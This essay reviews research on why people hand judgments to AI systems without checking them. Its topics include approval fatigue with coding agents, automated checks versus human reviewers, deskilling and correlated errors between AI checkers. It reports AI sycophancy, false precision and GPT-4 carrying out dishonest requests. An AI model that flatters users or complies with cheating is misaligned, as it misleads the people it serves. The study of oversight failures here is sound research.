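To compare human reviewers with an automated check, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding a person would have caught about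 5 per cent of them.

Anthropic sells the product and wants people to leave it running for hours, so these results suit it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at home. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these doubts to remove entirely.

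Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests out of habit. The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of that, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. Some may only want a different plan, but this pattern fits the checking rule, since checking a plan can prevent many more bad actions than checking a routine command.

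The testers' attention also declined. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If, to use invented figures, one command in 10,000 would do $50,000 of damage, reading a request saves 85 cents on average at the start of a session and 25 cents near the end. Ten seconds of attention from a programmer paid $90 an hour costs 25 cents. The programmer would therefore gain from reading requests early in the session but only break even near the end, when approving requests unread might be sensible. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to a company's live systems, where the possible damage is much larger.

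### Finding out the error rate

These calculations all need a value for p, which people seldom have. How sure they feel is a poor guide, since confidence barely tracked the AI's errors among Shaw and Nave's participants or the programmers who supervised a coding agent. People can also be too suspicious, as Skitka's students were of their monitoring aid. Asking the AI how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either, because GPT-5-mini's confidence was only weakly related to its mistakes.

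A past record would be better, but people get one only by checking. The office worker who sends out quotations unread learns about an error only if a customer complains. To be 95 per cent sure that no more than one draft in 20 contains a serious error, she would have to read about 150 drafts in a row and find nothing wrong. She needs that many because she catches only four errors in ten, so if 5 per cent of drafts contained an error, she would find one in only 2 per cent of them. At $10 a draft, the check would cost $1,500. A firm that sends thousands of quotations could easily afford that, and could then reasonably stop reading most of them.

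The manager can't do the same, because she approves a haulage contract only once every few years. Her chatbot's record with emails and meeting notes is a poor guide to how well it judges contracts, and published tests of other models on research papers are not much better. If she delegates because she thinks the tool is usually right, she is relying on an error rate that nobody has measured for this kind of decision.

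Her one piece of evidence about p is that she recognised the report as machine-written. Her colleague's lack of effort may understandably make her reluctant to spend an afternoon checking it. Under the rule, however, his lack of effort matters only because it raises the chance of an error, so detection should make her more willing to check. She could also have rung him to ask where the 14 per cent came from, which might have cost $5 of her time, far less than checking the invoices. With $50,000 at stake, the call would have been worth making unless the chance of an error was below one in 1,000, even if it had only one chance in ten of exposing any error.

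## The view that incentives reward delegation and spread the blame

On this view, people leave judgments to AI because careful checking takes more effort than it is worth to them personally, because they have too much to read, and because a decision made with a tool feels less like their own. A $5 phone call about the haulage report would have been cheap for the manager's company, which stood to lose $50,000, but the manager herself had less reason to make it if little of that loss would reach her.

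Most of the evidence covers workload, delegation and blame. The surveys of poor AI-generated work in offices are based on answers from people who had recognised it, but they don't record whether those people then used AI to deal with it.

### Who pays for a check and who bears the loss

The checking rule treats the person who makes the effort and the person who suffers the loss as the same. If the checker bears only a share s of the loss, checking pays for her when

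p × q × s × L > c

In the quotation example, the firm breaks even on each $10 reading, but a reviewer who bears a tenth of the $500 loss gains only $1 from the reading.

The difference matters more when a check is clearly worthwhile. Spending an afternoon checking the haulage invoices would cost $200 and save the company $1,000 on average. If the manager bears a tenth of the cost of a bad contract, perhaps through a smaller bonus, the check saves her only $100. She is better off not checking if she would have to do it in her own time. During working hours, her employer pays for the time, and she gives up only whatever else she could have finished. The mechanism should therefore be weak among salaried staff with time set aside for checking and strong among people who are not paid to check.

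Verma notes that nearly all peer reviewers are unpaid and that many are graduate students or junior academics who already have too much to do. A reviewer who misses an error in a stranger's paper usually loses very little.

She has even less reason to read carefully when others are reviewing the same paper. Suppose there are four reviewers, including her, and each would independently catch 40 per cent of serious errors. The other three would all miss a given error about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so she would be the only one to catch it about 9 per cent of the time. If the other figures are the same as in the quotation example, a careful reading would be worth about 22 cents to her. All four can reason this way, and if they do, nobody reads the paper properly.

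Some evidence suggests that people check more when more depends on it. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected faulty advice more often when they received pay and feedback. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

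People can also be careless when nothing depends on the result. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email on mobile phones, participants answered messages according to a briefing, either by typing or with AI help. With one of the AI tools, the share of replies that missed key points of the briefing was 10 per cent higher than with typing. Replies that people accepted without writing any instructions for the AI did worst, with only half following the briefing. A bad reply had no consequences for the participants, so they may have just wanted to finish. But the researchers didn't compare them with people who had something to lose, and also thought participants might have monitored the results less closely, which is the explanation based on attention.

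### More text, and sometimes more readers

Generative AI lets people produce text faster than others can read it. If the number of readers stays the same, each has more to judge and less time per item.

According to Verma, AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors, about twice as many papers as the year before. But the organisers also tripled the programme committee, which oversees the reviewing, to 28,000 people, so the number of papers per committee member fell by about a third. At ICLR, reviewers wrote just over four reviews each.

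Reviewing may still have been hard despite these averages. A conference that triples its committee in a year probably has to accept many inexperienced reviewers, and four careful reviews are a lot of unpaid work. The AAAI's organisers evidently doubted that people could manage alone, since they introduced AI reviews in response to the huge number of papers.

Machine writing probably accounts for only part of the growth in submissions. More people now work on AI, and Pangram's detector classed most ICLR papers as mostly human-written.

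In software, the number of human readers has been harder to increase. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that programmers were adding more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of it. The rate was far lower for accounts that submit code from fleets of automated agents. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, which would lower comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

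Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model) to read the code the first one produced. Roon said people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, said he barely looks at raw code any more.

Of everything reported about the volume of machine-written work, roon's remark comes closest to the manager's behaviour. The researchers in the post know that a machine wrote the material, and some could presumably judge it themselves, but they give it to another copy of the same machine. However, this is one post by one person, and if roon is right that the researchers have no choice, "abdication" is the wrong word for what they do.

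### Poor AI work between colleagues

*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) uses the term "workslop" for low-effort AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In a survey of 1,150 full-time American employees, 41 per cent recalled a specific case of receiving workslop that had affected their work, and 53 per cent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

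Those who sent workslop mostly said they had too much work. Some employers also reward the use of AI for its own sake. In the same survey, 41 per cent said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and an executive vice president complained that the company prized quantity and "use of AI" above quality. An employee in such a company has a reason to delegate even when it saves no time. Two of the three researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and their conclusion that workslop is a failure of management suits that business. People may also prefer to say in a survey that they are overworked than that they couldn't be bothered.

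People do not report overwhelming amounts of workslop. Fortune (2025) reports that employees spent just under two hours dealing with each item. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) puts the share of people who received workslop at 38 per cent and the time they spent on it at about 3.4 hours a month. If both estimates are right, the average recipient dealt with fewer than two items a month. The estimates exclude good machine-written work and bad work that nobody recognised, so the total amount people had to read could be much higher.

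The two hours also weaken workslop as evidence of delegation, because these recipients apparently interpreted, corrected or redid the work rather than pasting it into a chatbot and approving it. But people were recalling items that had caused them trouble, so the manager wouldn't have reported the haulage proposal, which took her a few minutes and seemed fine to her.

### Shifting blame to another person

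A person who lets someone else decide may feel less responsible for the result. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired an agent could keep most of the money without personally refusing to share it.

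In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame people escape by delegating. They put Swiss students into groups of four, with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair split gave the first two players 9 each and the other two, the receivers, 1 each. The first player could choose the split or leave the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split.

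In some groups, one of the receivers could then give up one point to deduct as many as seven from the other players. The researchers used these deductions as a measure of blame. In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40 per cent of the time. The average deductions after an unfair split were as follows.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
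|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to the die, and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the first player's punishment by about 70 per cent. First players seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when receivers couldn't punish anyone. There were only about 35 first players in each condition, but the difference was highly significant. In another version, which had ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

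The die protected the first player less. In the groups with a die, receivers took 4.64 points from a first player who chose the unfair split directly, and delegating to the die reduced this by only about a third. A chatbot can weigh a proposal and give reasons, as the second player can, but like the die it has nothing that anyone can take away. If the manager's colleagues regard her chatbot as a device, she will probably keep most of the blame for a bad contract.

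The receivers also knew who had made the choice, whereas the manager's company doesn't know that she asked a chatbot. She can share the blame with the chatbot only by admitting that she used it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in a person and led others to judge them less competent. She might well prefer being blamed for an honest mistake about haulage to admitting that she used AI.

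### Cheating through a machine

Delegation could still ease her own conscience, even if nobody else hears of it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied something similar by having participants roll a die in private and report the result ten times. Participants earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

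In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. Among those who reported for themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The figure fell to about 75 per cent when people wrote out which number the machine should report for each roll, and to about 50 per cent when they chose examples for the machine to learn from. When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. The researchers argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without stating it.

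For the 15 per cent figure, the researchers counted only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings as honest, so a person who moved it one notch counted as a partial cheat. But they found the same pattern when they analysed the reported die rolls instead. A summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where some of the researchers work, says that between a third and a half of the people using the dial cheated as much as they could.

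A second study, with 801 people, is more informative about why people delegate because it let participants choose whether to use the machine. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the machine accepted vague instructions, as they should if they delegate to avoid feeling responsible. But about half delegated whichever way of giving instructions they were offered. The results show that people behave worse after delegating, but give little support to the idea that they delegate for that purpose.

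The effect was smaller with chatbots, which take instructions in ordinary language. When 390 people wrote instructions for a machine and for a human agent, they classed about a quarter of the instructions as requests to cheat, with no clear difference between the two agents. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, while human agents carried out 42 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often.

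The manager's question resembles the setting on the dial only in being vague. She didn't ask her chatbot to lie. By asking whether to approve the proposal, she avoided saying, even to herself, that she was going to approve it without opening the invoices, which most people would find hard to write. This comparison is a guess about her motives, since Köbis and colleagues studied dishonesty for money, not carelessness.

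Delegating to machines can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough in total.

### Whether a careless sender deserves a careful reader

None of these incentives depends on who wrote the haulage report. The manager would bear the same share of the loss, and have the same pile of messages, if her colleague had written all nine pages himself. Reciprocity is different because detecting machine-written text can affect it. If she sees that he made no effort, she may feel no obligation to make one herself.

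There is good evidence for the first half of this idea. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which recipients took AI use as a sign of low effort and insincerity, and others in which people judged work by the effort they believed had gone into it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted, so an AI-assisted apology is weaker evidence that the sender is sorry. In BetterUp's figures from the workslop survey, about half of recipients thought the sender less creative, capable and reliable, and 42 per cent thought the sender less trustworthy.

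The second half, that readers then make less effort themselves, has much weaker support. The experiment on AI-assisted messages did not test how people behaved afterwards, and the workslop figures describe feelings and opinions. Some of the anecdotes are suggestive. Niederhoffer and colleagues describe an employee who noticed that a performance review didn't sound like their manager and that it reused parts of their self-evaluation. The employee felt unappreciated and "gave up all hope" of promotion. This employee detected machine-written text and lost motivation, but had no judgment to pass on to an AI tool.

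Data from the same survey could provide a better test, because Niederhoffer and colleagues asked people about both receiving and sending workslop. If recipients sent more of it than other people with similar workloads, reciprocity would be a plausible reason, but a company that pushes everyone to use AI would produce the same pattern.

Reciprocity also justifies less than it seems to. The manager may owe her colleague nothing, but a bad contract would hurt the company, which has done nothing to deserve a careless reading. The feeling makes more sense for a teacher, whose comments are meant to help a student improve and lose most of their purpose if the student didn't write the essay. Even then, the teacher could hand the essay back and ask for another, just as the manager could have asked her colleague to explain the 14 per cent himself. Using a chatbot lets the teacher and the manager avoid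 an awkward conversation, which may explain their choice better than a wish to answer carelessness with carelessness.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who rely on machines often carry the blame alone, which suggests that delegation does not reliably spread it. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, but may have had little control over what happened.

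Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automated systems had made it hard for the operators to understand what was happening.

*Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) reports a small experiment that points in the same direction. It changed Bartling and Fischbacher's game so that the person who received the decision could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Other players punished this intermediary more than they did when the first player had chosen an unfair outcome directly, but not when the intermediary only triggered a random draw. Making a choice was apparently enough to attract blame, even when no available choice was fair. An employee whose job is to click "approve" on an AI system's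 output makes this kind of choice hundreds of times a week.

Elish's argument conflicts with the idea that delegation spreads the blame, and the documented cases mostly support her. ICML's organisers rejected the papers of reviewers who had used a chatbot, and Benj Edwards took full responsibility for quotations that ChatGPT had produced. In the laboratory games, first players escaped blame by shifting it to another person, but software may be unable to take the blame, which would then fall on whoever signed the work.

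Both ideas can be true if they apply at different times or to different people. A manager may feel less responsible when she approves the contract, then find six months later that everyone holds her responsible for it. A company may also shift blame downwards by having AI assess 300 proposals a day and one employee sign them, which saves the cost of real oversight and still leaves somebody to blame. That employee is in a moral crumple zone, but the haulage manager isn't, at least in Elish's sense, because she chose to use the chatbot and could have opened the invoices at any time.

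### Confidence, and losses of one's own

Incentives can explain why people don't check an AI's work, but not why they then feel sure that it is right. A manager who approves a proposal because others will bear the consequences of any mistake doesn't need to believe that it is sound. Yet most of the programmers who left defects in an agent's code were confident that it met the requirements, although they had little to gain from feeling that way. People do sometimes talk themselves into convenient beliefs, so the manager might decide that the proposal is good because she doesn't want to spend the afternoon checking it. But that explanation relies on self-deception, which brings it closer to the view that people stop judging without noticing.

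The view explains even less when people delegate their own decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign the lease on her flat bears the whole loss if it overlooks a clause about repairs, so s in the formula is 1. She also has no pile of other people's leases to read and nobody to blame. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants with their own money at stake still followed most of the faulty advice.

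Researchers could test this view directly by asking the same managers to review two similar contracts, one for their employer and one for themselves, and recording how long they spent on each and whether they let a chatbot decide. If the managers checked the figures for their own contract but not for their employer's, incentives would explain much of the difference. If they treated both alike, a larger bonus for careful checking would probably change very little.

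## The view that AI tools and long use weaken the ability to judge

On this view, people who use AI for a long time lose the practice that good judgment depends on, and the tools behave in ways that encourage people to leave decisions to them. A larger bonus wouldn't help a manager who can no longer tell which cost is missing from the haulage invoices. The evidence comes from control rooms, hospitals, essay writing and records of chatbot use. It covers delegation and skill at the underlying task, but none of it measures whether people can detect machine-written text.

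### Bainbridge's control rooms

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work while a person watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. An experienced operator who runs a plant by hand can bring it to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may handle the plant like a beginner. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

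Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, which someone who only watches can't do. Bainbridge adds that operators need an up-to-date picture of the process, which a person who has to take over suddenly doesn't have. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

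The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running plants themselves. Bainbridge warned that later generations couldn't be expected to have those skills. By the same reasoning, a manager who learned to read a costing before chatbots existed may still be able to judge one, while a trainee who has always had a chatbot may never learn how.

Part of the argument applies even to people who have lost no skill. A company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If she can't follow the computer's reasoning as it works, she can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

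However, Bainbridge's operators were reluctant to give up their work. At one automated plant, they switched the process back to manual during the night shift unless managers were there to stop them. She connects this with how much skill matters to people's status and to their confidence that they could take over. Running the plant was these operators' whole job, whereas the haulage report was one of forty messages in the manager's inbox. The argument explains how people lose an ability once a machine does the work, but it gives little reason to expect that they will want the machine to do it.

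### From watching plants to approving agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

This view begins with the two roles a person has when she uses an AI agent. A programmer who asks an agent to clean up a customer database wants the job done quickly, but she also has to stop it from deleting the wrong records. To do that, she has to follow its plans, its stated reasoning, the tools it picks and its exchanges with other programs. The agent produces all this faster than she can read it, and some of it disappears as the work goes on. She may not even be able to find out why the agent changed its plan.

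As the agent keeps asking for permission, people develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's testers showed this kind of decline within a single session, but a tester who was only tired or bored might do as well as ever the next morning.

Skill fades more slowly, as a programmer who leaves most of the coding to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became so distant from the code they had to review that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. They add that experts rely on AI too much when a task lies slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a survey by Lee and colleagues in which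 office workers who often used generative AI reported making less mental effort and moving from "doing" to "overseeing".

Developers train models partly on people's reactions to the models' output. Suppose a tired programmer approves a plan because it reads well, and the model's developer counts her approval as a success. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next programmer less careful too. This could happen without any developer intending it.

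The training step is the most speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the feedback loop "potential". They note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They regard this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also reduce the damage from careless human approvals.

They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good answer for coding agents, but it is less convincing for the manager's chatbot, which gave her a page she could think about for as long as she wanted.

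### Agreement, confidence and finished answers

The other half of the view is about how the models behave, which could affect people from their first use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what the user valued or did afterwards. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the classifications were within one level of a person's rating,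 on a four-level scale.

One behaviour they found is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In conversations with a moderate or severe potential to create false beliefs, sycophantic agreement was the most common cause, and outright invention was rare. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models took the user's side more often than human judges did, yet users preferred and trusted these models more. A manager who asks "This looks fine, doesn't it?" is therefore more likely to be told that it does. The haulage manager asked a more neutral question, so sycophancy probably influenced her less.

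The next most common cause was false precision, where Claude gave exact details about things nobody could know. In some conversations about romance, it estimated probabilities and told users to wait three or four hours before sending a message. The 14 per cent in the haulage report may have a similar effect, because an exact figure sounds as if someone has calculated it.

A chatbot also usually gives one finished answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. The manager saw a recommendation before she formed a view of the contract. Showing more than one answer may not help much, though, since people in Xu and colleagues' study saw two and still seldom caught the AI's mistakes.

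Users can also let a chatbot decide what they do next. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude "what should I say", sent its text almost unchanged and returned immediately to ask what to do next. Such complete scripts were the most common way Claude took over actions that involved users' personal values. A few users later regretted sending the messages, and some said "it wasn't me".

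A chatbot may also offer to do the next step before anyone asks. For instance, it may assess a proposal and then offer to draft the approval email. The conversations are weak evidence that such offers cause people to delegate, because users very often asked for instructions themselves. They show only that people accept a finished script when they get one.

### How common this is, and whether users mind

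About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to create false beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 per cent for those about software development.

The low rate for software may understate how often programmers delegate, because the researchers were studying decisions that involve personal values and classed help with purely technical tasks as harmless. A programmer could accept every line of Claude's code unread without being counted.

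Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that users had already acted against their own values, and they often expressed regret. People may therefore enjoy being told what to do until it goes wrong. These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less directive answer.

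Sharma and colleagues also tested something close to the feedback loop. Developers train chatbots with the help of preference models, which predict the answers people will like. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. Picking answers this way made little difference to how often Claude went along with the request, so the preference model in this test would not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have corrected it either.

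The study by Sharma and colleagues isn't evidence of deskilling. They distinguish losing a skill from losing control of something important, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, who has lost only the skill. They also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person became more dependent over time.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

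The best-known evidence that AI weakens a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Researchers often measure a doctor's skill by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that had introduced AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. All 19 doctors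 were experts, and The Hospitalist reports that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of that size could mean missed cancers, but the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Differences in the patients or the time of year might account for some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it. The search for *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this observational study.

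A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

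| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Among the individual doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The trial doesn't rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

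Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had developed a habit of relying on the software rather than permanently lost a skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Like the Polish doctors, the manager has not stopped using AI, and she uses her chatbot every day.

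Some evidence even suggests that AI can help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with this kind of software later did better when they worked independently, although the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. This goes against Bainbridge's fear about later generations. One possible reason is that the software only marks a spot on the screen, and the trainee can immediately check whether there is a growth. A trainee manager who uses a chatbot to assess a contract may not learn for months whether the assessment was right.

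### Essays and homework

The manager has to weigh an argument, which is different from spotting things in a colonoscopy image. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to her work in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They had 54 people write essays with a language model, a search engine or no tool, with 18 people in each group. Participants used the same tool in three sessions. The researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through sensors on the scalp.

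Kosmyna and colleagues reported that people who wrote with a language model had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, people who had used the model wrote without it, and the researchers reported that the differences didn't fully disappear. They call the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

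In a comment on that paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) list serious problems. They calculate that a reliable study of this design would need about 159 people, but only 18 took part in the fourth session, which matters most for lasting effects. Those 18 wrote on topics they had already written about, and no comparison group kept the same tool. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in that session.

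The critics accept that people who used the language model were worse at quoting their own essays. But people who used a search engine quoted as well as those with no tool, so not every outside aid has this effect. Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy rather than less thinking. Someone who remembers little of an essay that a chatbot mostly wrote may never have learned it, and may still be able to judge someone else's. Mitchell and colleagues cite the EEG results, but these give their argument little support.

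A randomised experiment on effort by Georgiou (2025), *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, has a similar limit. Georgiou assigned people to write an argument with or without ChatGPT, then asked how hard they had concentrated and how deeply they had thought. People with ChatGPT scored lower. This shows that they made less effort on that task, but it doesn't show that they had become less able to make an effort.

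The largest body of data comes from students. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. The analysis is observational, and other things in students' lives changed over those ten years. The students may also never have learned the material, so the findings fit Bainbridge's warning about later generations better than the case of a manager who once knew how to read an invoice.

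### Recognising the prose and delegating on the first day

The manager recognised her colleague's report as machine-written half a page in, which is compatible with the argument about practice. Every day that she uses a chatbot, she gets practice at recognising its prose, but she gets none at working through the costings she passes to it. Her detection could therefore improve while her judgment of haulage proposals gets worse. Russell and colleagues' best detectors were heavy users, but nobody has tested whether such people are also losing skill in their own subjects. They might not notice the loss, because spotting a chatbot's work so easily could make them feel that they are still sharp readers.

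The manager never tried to judge the proposal, so we can't tell whether her ability to do so has weakened. She also approves such contracts too rarely to have developed much skill to lose. Deskilling is more plausible for a programmer who used to review code every day and now asks an agent to do it.

Deskilling also can't explain why people delegate on their first day with a tool. Skitka's students and the participants in the 1993 flight simulator experiment came to rely on an unfamiliar aid within one or a few sessions. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the faulty advice they got over only seven puzzles, although many had probably used other chatbots before. The models' behaviour is a better explanation in these early cases, because a chatbot is fluent and confident from the first question, but it doesn't explain why people decide to ask that question.

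Loss of skill better explains why people find it hard to stop delegating. Under the checking rule, a person who catches fewer errors has less reason to check, and if she stops checking she gets even less practice. The manager might begin by delegating to save an afternoon and find after some years that she can't assess a costing at all. She would then no longer be abdicating, since she couldn't make the judgment herself. But she would still be responsible for letting the skill lapse, unless her employer never gave her time to keep it up.

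## Whether a second AI is an independent check on the first

A person who can no longer judge a costing would face less risk if a second AI reliably caught the first one's mistakes. The manager asked only her own chatbot to assess the haulage report that her colleague's chatbot had written. The evidence on whether AI catches such mistakes comes from tests of AI models as checkers. These tests didn't measure whether people had detected machine-written text, but the results affect what people should do when they have.

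### How shared errors change the choice of checker

A checker is independent of a writer if it catches the writer's errors at least as easily as other errors. Two systems have correlated errors if they tend to go wrong on the same items, which makes each a weak check on the other.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's texts contain 100 errors. An AI checker misses 20 per cent of errors in general, and a human checker misses 40 per cent. But the AI misses 60 per cent of the errors that both it and the writing model tend to make. If all 100 errors are of this kind, 60 survive the AI's check and 40 survive the human's, even though the AI is the better checker in general.

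If only a fraction s of the errors are shared, and the AI misses 20 per cent of the others, the number that survive its check is

20(1 − s) + 60s = 20 + 40s

This reaches 40 when s is 0.5, so the AI is the better choice as long as it shares fewer than half of the errors. The value of s is probably low for text that a person wrote but may be high for machine-written text. A reader who recognises a chatbot's prose therefore has a reason to check it herself, even if she believes that AI is usually more accurate than she is.

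But she can't tell what s is by detecting that a machine wrote the text. The 14 per cent in the haulage report may have been in the notes the colleague typed in, in which case any error in the figure is his.

She can also use both checkers. If the human checks the texts after the AI and still misses 40 per cent of the remaining 60 errors, 24 survive. But if the AI's approval makes the human relax and miss 70 per cent, 42 survive, more than if the human had worked alone.

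### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice.

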